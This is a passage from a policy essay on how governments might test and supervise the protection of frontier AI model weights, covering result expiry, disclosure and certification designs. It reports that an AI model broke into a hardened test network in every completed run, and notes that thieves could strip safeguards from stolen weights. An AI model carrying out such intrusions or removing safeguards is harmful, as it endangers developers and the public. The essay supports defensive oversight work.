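A different test can also make results outdated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. The institute's network was hardened too, but the same model broke into it in every run it completed. The difference probably comes from the targets or the test conditions. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

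The $168 is well below the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale allows an amateur. This doesn't mean amateurs can now break into AI companies, because the public version of the model has safeguards and real companies have defenders. But someone who stole the weights of such a model could remove the safeguards, which could make the next theft easier.

In response to the institute's results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A three-year interval is therefore far too long for a rating or certificate from a test of weight security. It would be better for either to expire after a few months, or whenever a much more capable model appears.

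Findings stay accurate longer than pass-fail verdicts. If researchers have access to storage they don't need, that finding holds until someone changes their access. A finding's severity can still change. A weakness that only experts could exploit in July, after months of work, may be critical by December. Supervisors should reassess all open findings, including those the developer decided not to fix, whenever attackers' tools improve.

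Governments could also repeat part of the test with AI, by having each new model attack a replica of the developer's network. The attacks would cost little, at $168 a run, but the replica would be expensive, since the institute needed five months to design, build and secure its own network. A test on a replica without staff also wouldn't measure how quickly real defenders would respond.

### Who should see the result

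The government has to protect a full report on a developer's weaknesses almost as carefully as it protects the weights. The ECB treats its banks' test reports as highly sensitive and uses code names for the tested firms where appropriate. The government could go further and have officials read the full report only at the developer's offices, as DNB's supervisors did with the details of Dutch tests.

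But complete secrecy would leave the public relying on officials it can't check. If a stolen model helps criminals attack hospitals, the victims will have a reasonable claim to learn whether the government knew of the weakness and how long it waited, since they bear much of the risk.

A government can publish some lessons from its tests without helping attackers. CISA, the US cyber security agency, does this for some of its red team tests, in coordination with the organisations it tested. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes one such test, including what the defenders did, without naming the organisation. There are so few AI developers that readers might identify an unnamed one, so the government could wait until the developers have repaired the weaknesses and then publish the lessons from several tests together.

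It could also publish how many developers it tested, how many triggers they set off, and how long the repairs took. US nuclear regulators report to Congress every year on their security inspections. In 2015 they ran 21 mock attacks at commercial power reactors, according to RadWaste Monitor. Legislators could receive the details of the AI tests in a closed session.

Another option is for outside auditors to check whether the government's supervisor had accepted a weak plan, and to publish their conclusion but not the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that third parties verify developers' security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditors.

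Publicly naming a developer that has missed a repair deadline would put pressure on it, but would also show thieves which developer has an unrepaired weakness. The government should therefore name the developer only after an interim measure is in place, though it can inform the developer's board straight away.

### When each design fits

Reporting findings, which the supervisor then discusses with the developer, suits a government that is just starting to test. Officials and developers can learn how to run the attacks safely before much depends on the results. This approach also works in the long term if the supervisor is competent and has real powers, and if the most likely weaknesses don't lead directly to the weights.

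Triggers make sense once a theft could do serious and lasting harm. They need less legal backing than a certificate does, but the government must be able to order urgent measures. The EU's AI Office can already demand corrections, although its procedures may take longer than a day. In the US, the emergency power in the draft SAFE AI Act might work if its final wording covered weak security as well as dangerous models. Until then, developers could agree to the triggers by contract.

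A rating is most useful when people outside the government, such as large customers or insurers, will act on it. It is appropriate for testing against attackers that testers can imitate reasonably well, which in practice means up to about SL3. The government also has to be able to update the rating several times a year or, if it can't, should give it an early expiry date.

A certificate is justified when the theft of a model would be so harmful that not training it would be better than training it without adequate protection. Mitch and colleagues similarly conclude that strict, government-led standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm to society. They expect such standards to provide the most security but also the greatest burden on industry. The authority issuing certificates needs a settled standard and enough assessors, and it must be willing to refuse a certificate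 to a company that the government itself depends on.

A government can move from one design to another as these conditions change. IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against attacks by states. A government could begin with findings and triggers this year and use what the testers learn to write that standard. It could then require a certificate for the most dangerous models, while keeping the triggers for weights developers have already trained.
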